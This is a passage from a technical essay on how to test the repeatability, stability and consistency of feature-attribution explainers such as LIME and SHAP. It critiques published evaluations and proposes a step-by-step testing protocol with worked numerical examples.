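A fixed seed could explain both of LIME's scores. By default, LIME's software for tables sorts numerical values into ranges. Two different readings in the same ranges could then get identical explanations if LIME used the same random draws and the trees returned the same outputs for both. The identity score would still be 0%, because Honegger counts the need for a fixed seed as a failure. Rounding is another possibility, and the published results are not enough to determine the cause.

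Tree SHAP's 312 duplicates may not be errors, since readings that take the same branches in every tree should share an explanation.

### A low bar for stability

The stability test for house prices is easy to pass. An explainer with random scores would get a ρ above zero for about half of the houses, so a pass rate near 100% shows some relationship between inputs and explanations, but that relationship can be very weak. With 5,354 other houses, ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.014 by chance, so an explainer with a true correlation of 0.05 would pass almost every time.

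The correlations themselves tell the two explainers apart much better than the pass rates do:

| Spearman's ρ over 5,355 houses | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Highest | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Part of LIME's lower correlation may come from its sampling. The test uses one explanation per input, so the distance between two explanations includes variation between runs. If each of three scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, two explanations of the same input are typically about 0.24 apart, which is enough to hide a true difference of 0.1 between two neighbours. Tree SHAP has no sampling noise. Averaging several LIME runs per house would have shown how much of the gap comes from sampling.

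The definition of stability also does not specify how to measure the distance between inputs. In the housing data, lot sizes range from 520 to 1,651,359 square feet, while the number of bedrooms ranges from 0 to 33. With raw Euclidean distances, lot size would largely determine which houses count as similar, so anyone repeating the test should first put the features on a common scale.

The cluster test checks whether all inputs with the same predicted class have similar explanations, even if the inputs are far apart, so it doesn't measure neighbourhood consistency. Suppose a lender approves applicants for whom the example function is at least 3. It approves both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), whose Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2, 2). The model approves these applicants for different reasons, so an accurate explainer may fail the test. An explainer that gave every input in a class the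 same explanation would pass perfectly.

On the machine data with trees, LIME had 164 violations and SHAP had 316. LIME had fewer violations only because of the "no failure" class, which is hundreds of times more common than any failure. SHAP's clusters matched the predictions better in each of the four failure classes. For the fourth component, for example, the Jaccard similarity was 1.00 for SHAP and 0.91 for LIME.

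The choice of clustering method can also affect the similarity scores. For the neural network, Honegger first tried a method that put all but four explanations into a single cluster. Two methods without this problem gave LIME similarities of 0.94 and 0.53 for the third component, using the same explanations. SHAP's similarities did not depend on which of the two methods was used.

### Did Kernel SHAP really repeat itself?

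SHAP's perfect identity scores on the tree models are expected, because Tree SHAP draws no random numbers. Kernel SHAP's 100% on the neural network is harder to explain. The 19 features have 524,288 subsets, and the default described in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* would evaluate at most 2,086 of them, chosen partly at random. The scores can therefore depend on the internal seed, as Hwang and colleagues note.

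Kernel SHAP could have produced identical explanations in repeated runs by evaluating all the subsets or by using a fixed seed. Honegger describes SHAP in one passage as an exact method that goes through every combination, but writes in another that it samples. Seldon's *shap wrappers*, the documentation of a later software package, describes an option to fix Kernel SHAP's seed when it starts in a separate process, which would be pointless if the seed made no difference.

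It is also possible that nobody repeated the full run. It would have taken about two more weeks, and Honegger's rules allow a tester to check identity on a few inputs or by reading the explainer's documentation.

The evidence does not show which of these possibilities is correct. If Kernel SHAP depended on a fixed seed, its score under Honegger's own rule would fall from 100% to 0%, the same as LIME's.

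### An index built on four axioms

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* introduced in February 2026, covers a different set of changes. Its four axioms require an explanation to stay nearly the same when

1. the input changes by a little random noise,
2. a feature that nearly duplicates another is merged with it,
3. training or retraining changes the model slightly, or
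4. the data shift gradually, for instance with the seasons.

Each change has a score of its own, and data that form a time series have an additional one, which compares explanations at successive moments. Every score has the same form:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The drift, Δ, is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change. In the example function, increasing x1 from 1 to 1.1 moves the Shapley values by 0.2, so this step alone gives a score of 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83.

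The score depends on units unless the distance corrects for them. If the example function's output is in thousands of euros, converting it to euros raises the drift to 200 and lowers the score to 0.005, although the explanation means the same thing. The paper therefore recommends normalised distances such as the cosine distance. Yet it reports drifts of up to 32.6 for a control with random scores, although a cosine distance cannot exceed 2.

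The merging axiom can penalize an explainer even when it treats copied features fairly. Take the model 2·x1 + x2 + x3, where x3 is an exact copy of x2. The Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are (2, 1, 1). After merging the copies into one feature with the value 2, they are (2, 2). The definition compares the two explanations after deleting the copy's Shapley value from the original one, which leaves (2, 1). The drift is therefore 1 and the score is 0.5. Adding the copies' Shapley values instead would have given (2, 2) and a drift of zero. An appendix defines the same score differently, by replacing a feature with a near-copy of another and comparing the explanations before and after, so readers need to know which definition produced a given score.

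### What the index found

The main experiments used brain-wave recordings, movement data from smartphones and electricity demand in five Norwegian zones. They compared nine methods, including Integrated Gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT and the random control, with ten seeds and 500 random samples. These are some of the drifts for the brain-wave data, where lower is better:

| Method | Input noise | Merged features | Successive moments | Model updates |
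|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.026 | 0.968 |
| Random scores | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* concludes that widely used explainers are unreliable, especially when features overlap, but its numbers only weakly support such a broad claim. On all three data sets, random scores drifted less between successive moments than scores from Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT. Random scores redrawn at every moment should drift about as much between moments as they do under input noise, so the calculation must have treated the random control differently in the two measurements. One of SHAP's drifts on the movement data is −0.29, but an average of distances cannot be negative.

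MCIR, an earlier method from the same research group, gives a feature less credit if related features already carry its information. Its drift values of zero hold "by construction", according to a note, so they are not measurements. The paper also describes MCIR's scores as dependent on the input and the model, which is hard to reconcile with zero drift when either changes.

Some checks came out better. Switching between three kinds of distance hardly changed the ranking of the explainers (Spearman's ρ of at least 0.92). The paper also tests openly for the weakness of any index that rewards only constancy. It uses each explainer's scores to pick the most important features, trains a linear model on them, and measures how much of the variation that model predicts (R²):

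| Explainer | ERI for successive moments | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| One explanation per predicted class | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average explanation for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant scores | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In this table, explainers that score higher on the reliability index are less useful. The paper states that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and suggests using the index only together with a check of usefulness.

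### What one number hides

The index can also combine its scores into one by taking their average, weighted average, geometric mean or minimum. For gradient times input, the scores for noise, merging and successive moments are 0.88, 0.85 and 0.21. Their average is 0.64, their geometric mean 0.54 and their minimum 0.21. An explainer that scored 0.64 on all three would have the same average, but someone monitoring a power grid from hour to hour would have good reason to prefer it for its higher score on successive moments. The paper recommends reporting the minimum next to the average so that a serious failure remains visible.

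Combining the scores differently cannot add a requirement that the index leaves out. The index does not require explanations of different inputs to differ, so an explainer that gives every input the same explanation gets a perfect 1 under any combination. The index also has no separate score for repeatability. If an explainer relies on sampling, its run-to-run variance adds to the drift in every column, and a user cannot tell whether a low noise score comes from noise in the input or from the explainer's random draws.

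Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to combine measures of explanation quality. In Honegger's results on house prices, LIME and SHAP both pass nearly all the separability and stability checks. Only the separate identity check shows that LIME gives a different explanation each time it is run on the same input, and users would lose that information if the measures were combined into one score.

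### Testing the tests

The simplest way to check a measure of explanation quality is to try it on explainers whose behaviour is known. Max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a small radius, should give a bad result for random scores. Suppose an explainer ignores the example function and gives each feature a score of 1 plus a random amount between 0 and 0.01. Its max-sensitivity is at most 0.017, compared with 0.2 for exact Shapley values at a radius of 0.1, so the random explainer is more than ten times better by this measure. A rank correlation would reveal the randomness, because the explainer's ranking changes from run to run.

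A tester can check whether a measure gives consistent results even when nobody knows how good the explainers are. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow two such checks from psychological testing, following earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues. They developed these checks for measures that use mosaics of four photographs, where a good explanation of "sports car" should highlight the photographs of sports cars.

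Their check of "inter-rater reliability" treats each image as a judge that ranks the explainers by the measure. If the judges mostly agree, the ranking will probably hold for new images too. Krippendorff's α expresses the agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose one of two explainers wins on 90% of a large set of images. The rankings for two randomly chosen images then differ 18% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so α is 0.64. Applying this check to Honegger's results would show whether SHAP beats LIME on nearly every house or only on average. The mean correlations of 0.70 and 0.49 are not enough to tell which.

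The check of "inter-method reliability" concerns the images instead. A measure meant to find images that the model has difficulty with should pick out the same ones whichever explainer produced the maps. Fresz and colleagues note that little research has tested evaluation measures in this way. Consistent results can still be wrong, so these checks complement the random and constant controls but cannot replace them.

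### How common the tests are

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues gives an idea of where researchers have put their effort. It counts how many publications proposed a measure of each kind:

| Kind of test | Publications |
|---|---|
| Data with a built-in correct explanation | 119 |
| Changing features in order of importance and watching the output | 75 |
| Comparing the explanations of similar inputs | 19 |
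| Repeating the explanation of the same input | 11 |
| Searching for small changes that disrupt the explanation | 10 |
| Randomising the model's weights | 5 |

The counts cover original proposals, so they do not measure how often people use each test. A small count can also mean that a property is easy to measure, which is how Dembinsky and colleagues explain the short list of tests for repeated explanations. According to DFKI's online catalogue, only non-deterministic explainers need to be tested this way.

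Joint tests usually combine requirements like these with a measure of faithfulness. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* evaluates reiteration similarity and how closely the surrogate matches the model, both at the input and around it. It also tests whether a user can change the predicted class by following the explanation.

### A protocol

The procedure below applies these lessons to one model and one explainer. Its numbers are reasonable starting points for tabular data, not established standards.

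1. **Freeze the settings.** Save the model, the software version, the baseline, the background rows and the number of samples. Explain one input twice with the same seed. If the results differ, something other than the seed is random, such as dropout in the model, and you need to find it first.
2. **Choose the inputs.** Draw 200 at random from the cases the model will meet in use. If none of them fails a test, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Add a separate group of rare classes and unusual cases, so that a common class cannot hide them.
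3. **Set the thresholds before running anything.** Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures have clear ones, so derive them from what users will see. A lender that gives applicants three reasons might require the same three in 95% of run pairs, and score changes of at most 5% of the total.
4. **Test repeatability.** Explain each input with 20 different seeds. Five are too few: if one run in ten puts a different feature first, five runs all agree 59% of the time, but 20 runs only 12%. For each pair of runs, add up the absolute differences in the scores and divide by the total of the absolute scores, which removes the units. Also record whether the top feature and the top three change. Do this once with fixed background rows and once with new rows for every run.
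5. **Test neighbourhood consistency.** Make ten realistic neighbours of each input and keep those for which the model's output hardly changes. Explain each with 20 seeds and compare its average explanation with that of the original input. To see how much of the distance is noise, split the original's 20 runs into two halves and measure the distance between their averages. A neighbour that is no further away than this gives no evidence of instability.
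6. **Test separability.** The 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs. Among those with clearly different inputs, count the pairs whose average explanations are no further apart than the noise from step 5. Report both the number of pairs and the number of explanations involved, and examine some of them by hand, because different inputs can rightly share an explanation.
7. **Test implementation invariance** if the explainer looks inside the model. Rewrite the model without changing its function, for instance by adding two identical hidden units whose effects cancel, and explain 20 inputs again with the same seeds. A difference beyond rounding is a failure, but passing with one rewrite proves little. Explainers that only query outputs can skip this step.
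8. **Run the controls.** Put an explainer with constant scores and one with random scores through the same code. The constant one should show no change in steps 4 and 5 and fail step 6, and the random one should fail step 4. If they don't, correct the code or replace the measure. Add at least one measure of faithfulness, such as infidelity.
9. **Report the results separately.** Give the settings, the numbers of inputs and seeds, the median, the worst 5% of inputs and the share that missed each threshold, with a breakdown by predicted class. If somebody insists on one number, give the lowest score and name the test it came from.

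Steps 4 and 5 need about 44,000 explanations with fixed background rows. This takes 12 hours at one second per explanation, but five months at the five minutes that Kernel SHAP took in Honegger's test. Cutting the inputs to 20 reduces this to 15 days, but finding no failures would then only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

Better sampling can save more time than shrinking the test. ModelOriented, a collection of R packages, documents a Shapley estimator that pairs each random order with its reverse, keeps sampling until the scores are precise enough, and reports their standard errors. On the example function, the first pair gives exact scores with any seed and takes only seven queries per background row.

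On the same function, the scores from an estimator that averages over 101 independent random orders change between runs by about 4% of the total on average. This is within the lender's 5% tolerance, but half of the pairs of runs rank different features second, so the lender should tell the applicant that x2 and x3 are tied.

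## Whether repeatability must come first

The protocol tests repeatability before neighbourhood consistency, separability and implementation invariance. There are three possible reasons for this order, and they are not equally convincing. First, the other requirements may imply repeatability, so that an explainer without it cannot meet them. Second, testers may be unable to measure the other properties if the scores change from run to run. The third reason is more drastic, that an unrepeatable explanation may be worthless whatever its other properties.

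### Setting the change to zero

Most of the other requirements limit how much an explanation may change when the input or the model changes. We can test whether such a requirement implies repeatability by setting the change in the input or model to zero, so that the same model and input are explained twice.

Take neighbourhood consistency as a Lipschitz bound, and let the two explanations come from independent runs with seeds s and s′:

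‖E(f, x′, s′) − E(f, x, s)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x′, s and s′

If x′ = x, the bound L·‖x′ − x‖ is zero, so the two runs must give the same scores. In practice, testers divide by ‖x′ − x‖, so they have to leave out this case. The conclusion still holds if x has neighbours arbitrarily close to it. Two runs on x each differ from a run on x′ by at most L·‖x′ − x‖, so they differ from each other by at most 2L·‖x′ − x‖, which falls to zero as x′ approaches x. If the features are whole numbers and the nearest neighbour is 1 away, the argument only shows that two runs differ by at most 2L.

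Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same explanation for f and for every model g that has the same outputs as f. Since f is itself such a model, the requirement includes repeatability when it is applied across independent runs. The symmetry requirements of Crabbé and van der Schaar also include repeatability, because their set of transformations contains the identity, which leaves the input unchanged. For the identity, invariance and equivariance both reduce to repeatability.

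These derivations depend on the runs being independent. If both explanations use the same seed, setting the change to zero gives E(f, x, s) = E(f, x, s), which is true of any explainer. For example, an explainer that follows a single random order of the features returns (2·x1, x2·x3, 0) on the example function for half of the seeds and (2·x1, 0, x2·x3) for the other half. For any fixed seed, its scores change smoothly with the input and depend only on the model's outputs, so it satisfies neighbourhood consistency and implementation invariance. But at (1, 1, 1) it gives x2 a score of 1 in some runs and 0 in others. The two requirements, as defined at the start with one seed on both sides, therefore do not imply repeatability.

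A requirement with a tolerance implies repeatability only up to that tolerance. The exact Shapley values of the example function change by up to 0.2 within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1, 1), so the tolerance must be at least 0.2 for them to pass. Two runs on the same input may then also differ by 0.2. An explainer that averages over 101 random orders stays within this limit in about 96% of pairs of runs, yet half of the pairs rank x2 and x3 differently.

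Separability doesn't imply repeatability in any form. It requires different explanations for different inputs, so two identical explanations must come from identical inputs. But it doesn't constrain repeated explanations of the same input, so a method can satisfy separability and still explain an input differently from one run to the next.

Repeatability also does not follow from Honegger's stability test for house prices, which requires the distances between inputs and the distances between their explanations to have a Spearman's ρ above zero. Suppose an explainer adds random noise of up to ±0.01 to each exact Shapley value. In the earlier illustration of this test, the other explanations lay 1, 0 and 1.41 away from that of (1, 1, 1). The noise changes these distances by less than 0.04, so their order and the ρ of 0.5 stay the same, although no two runs give the same explanation. LIME could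 therefore fail Honegger's identity test completely and still pass nearly all the others.

Where the strict Lipschitz bound does imply repeatability, repeatability is worth testing early, because two runs that give different explanations for the same input refute the bound for every value of L. The implication does not justify making repeatability a separate requirement, since any explainer that meets the bound is already repeatable.

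### What the noise adds to a measurement

Run-to-run variance affects the measurement of the other properties in a way that can be worked out exactly. Let A be one feature's score at x in one run, and B its score at x′ in another. Write μ and μ′ for their averages over all seeds, and σ² and σ′² for their variances. The difference between the scores has three parts:

B − A = (μ′ − μ) + (B − μ′) − (A − μ)

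The first part is the true change, and the other two are the errors of the individual runs. Now square both sides and average over the seeds. The errors average zero, so their products with the true change drop out:

average of (B − A)² = (μ′ − μ)² + σ² + σ′² − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two errors rise and fall together. It is zero if the seeds are independent.

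In the example, let x be (1, 1, 1) and x′ be (1, 1, 1.1). The exact score of x2 goes from 0.5 to 0.55, so the true ratio of the change in score to the change in input is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. An explainer that averages over m random orders gives x2 the whole product in about half of them, and the product is 1 at x and 1.1 at x′. The variances are therefore 0.25/m and 0.3025/m. With 25 orders and independent seeds, the expected squared difference is

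0.0025 + 0.0100 + 0.0121 = 0.0246

Its square root is 0.157, which makes the measured ratio 1.57, about three times the true one. The table compares this with a longer run and with a shared seed.

| Orders per run | Seeds | Measured ratio (true value 0.5) | Standard deviation of x2's score at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | independent | 1.57 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | independent | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 25 | shared | 0.51 | 0.10 |

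With a shared seed, both runs credit the product to x2 in the same orders, so their errors nearly cancel. The measured ratio is almost right, although the score still varies as much between seeds as before. A tester who uses one seed throughout can therefore measure neighbourhood consistency well without learning anything about repeatability.

Smaller steps make the problem worse, because the noise doesn't shrink with the step. With 25 orders and independent seeds, a step of 0.01 in x3 gives a measured ratio of 14.2, while the true ratio is still 0.5.

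The tester can also use the formula to correct the measurement. If repeated runs on each input give variances of 0.0100 and 0.0121, subtracting them from 0.0246 leaves 0.0025, the square of the true change. This correction works even when the run-to-run variance is not zero, as long as it is known.

Subtraction can require many runs, however, because the formula holds on average and any single squared difference may be far from that average. Even with known variances, estimating the squared change with a standard error of 10% would take about 19,000 pairs of independent runs. With a shared seed, about 16 pairs would be enough. Sharing a seed works only if it controls the software's random choices, and Hwang and colleagues found that setting one did not control which subsets Kernel SHAP sampled.

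The correction works for averages of squares but not for maxima. If a tester explains the same pair of inputs 100 times with 25 orders and keeps the largest ratio, the result will typically be above 4. For measures based on the worst neighbour, such as the Lipschitz estimate, the tester therefore needs to average several runs for each neighbour before searching for the maximum. Rank correlations have no equally simple correction either.

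Subtraction also removes the advantage that noise gives an explainer in a separability test. For (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0.5), whose exact Shapley values are identical, the squared difference between the two scores for x2 averages 0.02 with 25 orders and independent seeds. Subtracting the two variances, 0.01 each, leaves zero, the correct value.

### A noise floor in practice

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used run-to-run variation as a baseline for comparison. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Keeping the model fixed, Patel replaced each person's age with a representative value for their age group. With three groups of equal width, for instance, everybody under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2. Patel used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for 120 people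 under each of six groupings, which had three, five or ten groups of either equal width or roughly equal size.

For Kernel SHAP, Patel proved that this is the same as explaining the unchanged model at the rounded age, with the background ages rounded too. The experiment is therefore close to a test of neighbourhood consistency, although the background changes along with the input. This exact equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because LIME draws its perturbations from the original ages.

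To obtain a noise floor, Patel ran each explainer on the original data with different seeds and measured how much the score for age changed. The median change was 0.00036 for Kernel SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. These figures are on different scales, so each applies only to its own explainer. The table gives the median change caused by the grouping as a multiple of the explainer's noise floor.

| Grouping of ages | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
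|---|---|---|
| 3 groups, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 groups, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 groups, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 groups, similar size | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 groups, similar size | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 groups, similar size | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Kernel SHAP's scores changed by more than its floor under all six groupings, while LIME's did so under only two. Without the floor for comparison, every change in LIME's scores could have been mistaken for an effect of the grouping. Patel recommends that anyone claiming a processing step destabilises explanations also report how much the explanations vary when nothing is changed.

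An effect can be real even when its multiple is below 1. Patel compared the original and grouped ages with the same seed but computed the floor from different seeds, so noise largely cancels in the comparison but not in the floor. For the example function, with 25 orders and a shared seed, the step from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1.1) moves x2's score by about 0.051, close to the true 0.05. Two runs on the same input with different seeds typically differ by 0.141, so the multiple is only 0.36 even though the change is real and accurately measured. As Patel notes, the multiple shows whether somebody comparing two single runs could notice the effect.

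Other experiments have measured run-to-run variance separately from a larger source of variation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies why accurate models of different types get different attributions. As a control, it reports a variance between runs of 0.007 for Kernel SHAP and zero for Tree SHAP, compared with 0.145 between models. Kernel SHAP was not strictly repeatable, but its variance between runs was about a twentieth of the variance between models, too small to have caused it.

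The noise is sometimes larger. Hwang and colleagues retrained models with new seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, and separately redrew the explainer's background rows while keeping the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the rows on the smaller data sets, but less on the larger ones. On the larger data sets, someone who compared one explanation per retrained model, with new background rows each time, could easily blame the models for variation that came from the explainer.

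### Can a randomised explanation be accurate?

Honegger gives a stronger reason for putting repeatability first, arguing that an explainer that gives different explanations for identical inputs "cannot possibly be accurate, due to the random element involved".

Averaging over random orders is a counterexample. The estimate for x2 is unbiased, meaning that its average over all seeds is the exact value of 0.5. For any estimate, the average squared error is

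bias² + variance

Here the bias is zero, so the typical error is the standard deviation between runs, 0.5/√m. An explainer that always uses the order x1, x2, x3 returns (2, 0, 1) every time, so its error for x2 is always 0.5. The randomised explainer has the same typical error with one order, but its typical error falls to 0.1 with 25 orders and 0.01 with 2,500. In this example, fixing the order removes the only means of reducing the error.

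Honegger's own account of Shapley values conflicts with the claim. Honegger describes how to estimate a feature's contribution by drawing other features' values at random, and notes that the estimates improve with repetition, which could not happen if randomness ruled out accuracy.

Read strictly, the claim is nearly right. Two different sets of scores cannot both equal the exact Shapley values, so a randomised explainer cannot be exactly right in every run. With an odd number of orders, it is never exactly right about x2 in the example. But few people need exact scores. An explainer with a typical error of 0.01 still gets 0% on the identity test, so the test does not measure the size of the error.

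A better argument for repeatability comes from measurement theory, the study of how well tests and scales measure what they are meant to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains the field's main distinction, between validity and reliability. Systematic errors reduce validity, which is how well a measurement captures the intended quantity, while random errors reduce reliability by making repeated measurements inconsistent. Fresz and colleagues add that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

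Both papers apply these ideas to methods of evaluation, but the reasoning carries over to explainers. One way to express reliability is the test-retest correlation, which *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses to assess its measures: compute everything twice and correlate the two sets of results. Suppose the exact scores for x2 vary across a lender's applicants with a standard deviation of 0.2, and sampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected correlation between two runs is

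0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8

The correlation between one run and the exact scores is the square root of this, or 0.89. One run's scores also cannot correlate above 0.89 with any other standard of correctness, as long as the noise is unrelated to that standard, so the limit holds even if people disagree about what the right explanation is.

Reliability in this sense is a matter of degree. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, the test-retest correlation is 0.998 and the limit is 0.999. The argument therefore supports keeping run-to-run variance low relative to the differences that matter, but not rejecting every explainer that uses random numbers.

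Repeatable scores can also be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that replaces the background rows with a few cluster centres found by k-means. This reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could differ sharply from those computed with all the training rows. For the example function, suppose half of the training rows are (0, 0, 0) and half are (0, 1, 1). At (1, 1, 1), x2 has a Shapley value of 0.5 against the first kind of row and 0 against the second, so its score for the full background is 0.25. A single cluster centre would be the average row, (0, 0.5, 0.5), and against that baseline x2 gets 0.375 in every run, a constant error of 0.125. Drawing 100 rows at random gives a typical error of only 0.025.

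Hwang and colleagues point out that a compressed background defines a different target, so scores computed with it are not necessarily bad estimates of that target. They are misleading if the user believes they describe the full training data.

It is also too strong to claim that an unrepeatable explanation is worthless, because parts of it may be repeatable. In the example, x1 scores 2 and ranks first in every run, however much x2 and x3 vary. An applicant who is told only the most important factor therefore gets a correct answer, even though the explainer fails the strict requirement.

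### Agreement between explainers

A user who can't check an explanation against a known answer might see whether a second explainer agrees with it. Schuster and Boge develop this idea into a set of criteria for trusting explanations, and put the robustness of each method before agreement between methods. They borrow the approach from the philosophy of science, and quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Scientists have more confidence in a result if several methods with different weaknesses produce it.

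Let z be an input together with the model's output for it, and let E and Ê be two explainers. Schuster and Boge call agreement between explainers "explanatory robustness" (ER) and define it by two conditions:

- **ER-1:** d(E(z), φ(Ê(z))) < ε. The two explanations of the same case should be close. The function φ converts one format into the other, for example by turning Shapley values into a heat map.
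- **ER-2:** if d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(E(z₁), φ(Ê(z₂))) > η. One explainer's account of a case should differ from the other's account of a very different case.

The second condition is meant to catch spurious agreement. Two explainers that both return (3, 2, 1) for every case agree perfectly, but their outputs also match across cases that have nothing in common.

"Explanation method robustness" (EMR) applies to one explainer at a time:

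- **EMR-1:** if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ. Similar cases should get similar explanations.
- **EMR-2:** if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > δ′. Very different cases should get different explanations.

EMR-1 is a form of neighbourhood consistency. EMR-2 is a form of separability, and both it and ER-2 can be softened with the limit on shared explanations described earlier. There are also versions for whole models instead of single cases. A user first checks that every explainer meets the EMR conditions and only then compares their explanations. Schuster and Boge choose this order because agreement between explainers could otherwise be a fluke.

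Repeatability is not listed as a separate condition, but EMR-1 covers it when z₁ and z₂ are the same case. Their distance is then zero, and their explanations may differ by less than δ. But the formula treats E as a function with one fixed output for each case, so read literally, it compares E(z) with itself and the distance is always zero. To test an explainer that samples, the tester has to compare explanations from two separate runs. Even then, δ has to be large enough to allow for real differences between neighbours, so it may be too large for two runs on the same case.

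The example function supports putting repeatability first. At (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley values are both (2, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose a user compares Integrated Gradients with Shapley values estimated from 25 random orders and requires a distance below 0.1. Sampling noise alone makes the comparison fail in about 42% of runs. A user who has not measured repeatability would then conclude that the two methods disagree.

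Noise can also make two explainers agree when they should not. In half of its runs, an explainer that follows a single random order matches one that always uses the order x1, x3, x2. In those runs, both give x2 a score of 1, twice the exact value.

If ER-1 held in every run, though, repeatability would follow, because any two runs of E would be within ε of the same explanation by Ê and therefore within 2ε of each other. The order matters because users usually compare one run of each explainer, and they cannot tell from that whether the explainers would agree in other runs.

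*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) treats comparing similar inputs and comparing several explainers as two variants of robustness testing, without ranking them. The two are worth separating because disagreement between runs of one explainer is always a sign of noise, while disagreement between explainers may mean only that they measure different things. On the example function, with a tolerance of 0.5, LIME with σ = 1 agrees with both the Shapley values (distance 0.33) and the gradients (0.38), but the Shapley values and the gradients do not agree with each other (0.71). All three are exact for the same prediction, so this disagreement is not noise.

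Schuster and Boge allow for this by requiring that the explainers have the same goal. But their example goals are broad, and all three explainers share one of them, explaining an individual decision. They also cite evidence that LIME and SHAP rarely agree, and conclude that there are currently insufficient grounds to trust either. That conclusion would be stronger if it were clear how much of the disagreement comes from sampling, how much from different questions and how much from error.

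Agreement between explainers is also weaker evidence if they share the same flaws. Kernel SHAP and LIME both fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on perturbed inputs, and either can mislead if the model behaves oddly on unrealistic perturbations. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. They leave the question of how well their criteria predict correctness to future experiments on data with known explanations.

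### Should correctness come first?

Some researchers reject the order altogether. DFKI's catalogue calls for repeatability tests only for non-deterministic explainers. For deterministic explainers, putting repeatability first would not rule out any bad explanations. This is true as long as the background rows and the model's outputs don't vary between runs either.

Dembinsky and colleagues propose a rough hierarchy with fidelity as the foundation, because an explanation that needn't reflect the model could be completely arbitrary. Repeatability and neighbourhood consistency come next, followed by brevity and plausibility. They add that the exact order depends on the application. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* doesn't rank its four axioms and requires an explainer to satisfy them all at once.

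The most radical objection comes from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*. They consider it "premature" to make explanations more robust or more consistent before anybody has defined what a correct explanation is. They propose that researchers should

1. find out what the users of an explanation need to know,
2. turn those needs into a formal problem,
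3. design a method that solves it,
4. analyse in theory whether the method meets the formal requirements,
5. test it on data where the correct answer is known, and
6. only then improve it in other respects.

They also regard axioms like those of Sundararajan and colleagues as useful sanity checks that don't define correctness.

Their main evidence comes from suppressor variables, which are features that improve a prediction without being related to the thing predicted. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. An attribution can then give age a high score, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease.

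In the simplest case, a measurement x1 equals the quantity of interest y minus an unrelated disturbance x2. The best model is x1 + x2, which cancels the disturbance and recovers y exactly. Suppose y is 1 and the disturbance is 3, so x1 is −2. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are (−2, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, as does LIME with enough samples and no ridge penalty. These scores are repeatable, agree across methods and change smoothly with the input. Yet the disturbance gets the largest score, even though it carries no information about y on its own.

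Whether these scores are wrong depends on the question being asked. Changing the entry for x2 from 3 to 0 while leaving x1 alone lowers the output from 1 to −2, so the score of 3 correctly describes the model as a function. Haufe and colleagues reply that such a change may be impossible in the real world. If the disturbance itself fell by 3, the measurement x1 would rise by 3 and the output would stay at 1. An engineer checking what the software does with its inputs can use the score, but it would mislead a doctor looking for causes of a disease.

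This is a strong argument against treating repeatability, or any combination of the invariance requirements, as proof of a good explanation, but a weaker one for postponing the measurement of repeatability. Step 5 of the proposal compares explanations with known answers, and a randomised explainer's result there depends on the seed. Testers need to know how much results vary between runs to tell whether one explainer is better than another or just had a lucky seed. They can also reject some explanations without defining correctness, such as when two runs give an applicant contradictory reasons.

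One has to define correctness before choosing a tolerance, because the acceptable amount of variation depends on the question. Using 25 random orders is enough to find which feature contributes most to the example's output, since x1 comes first in every run. But if the question is whether x2 contributes at least 0.45, about a third of runs with 25 orders give the wrong answer, and almost none do with 2,500.
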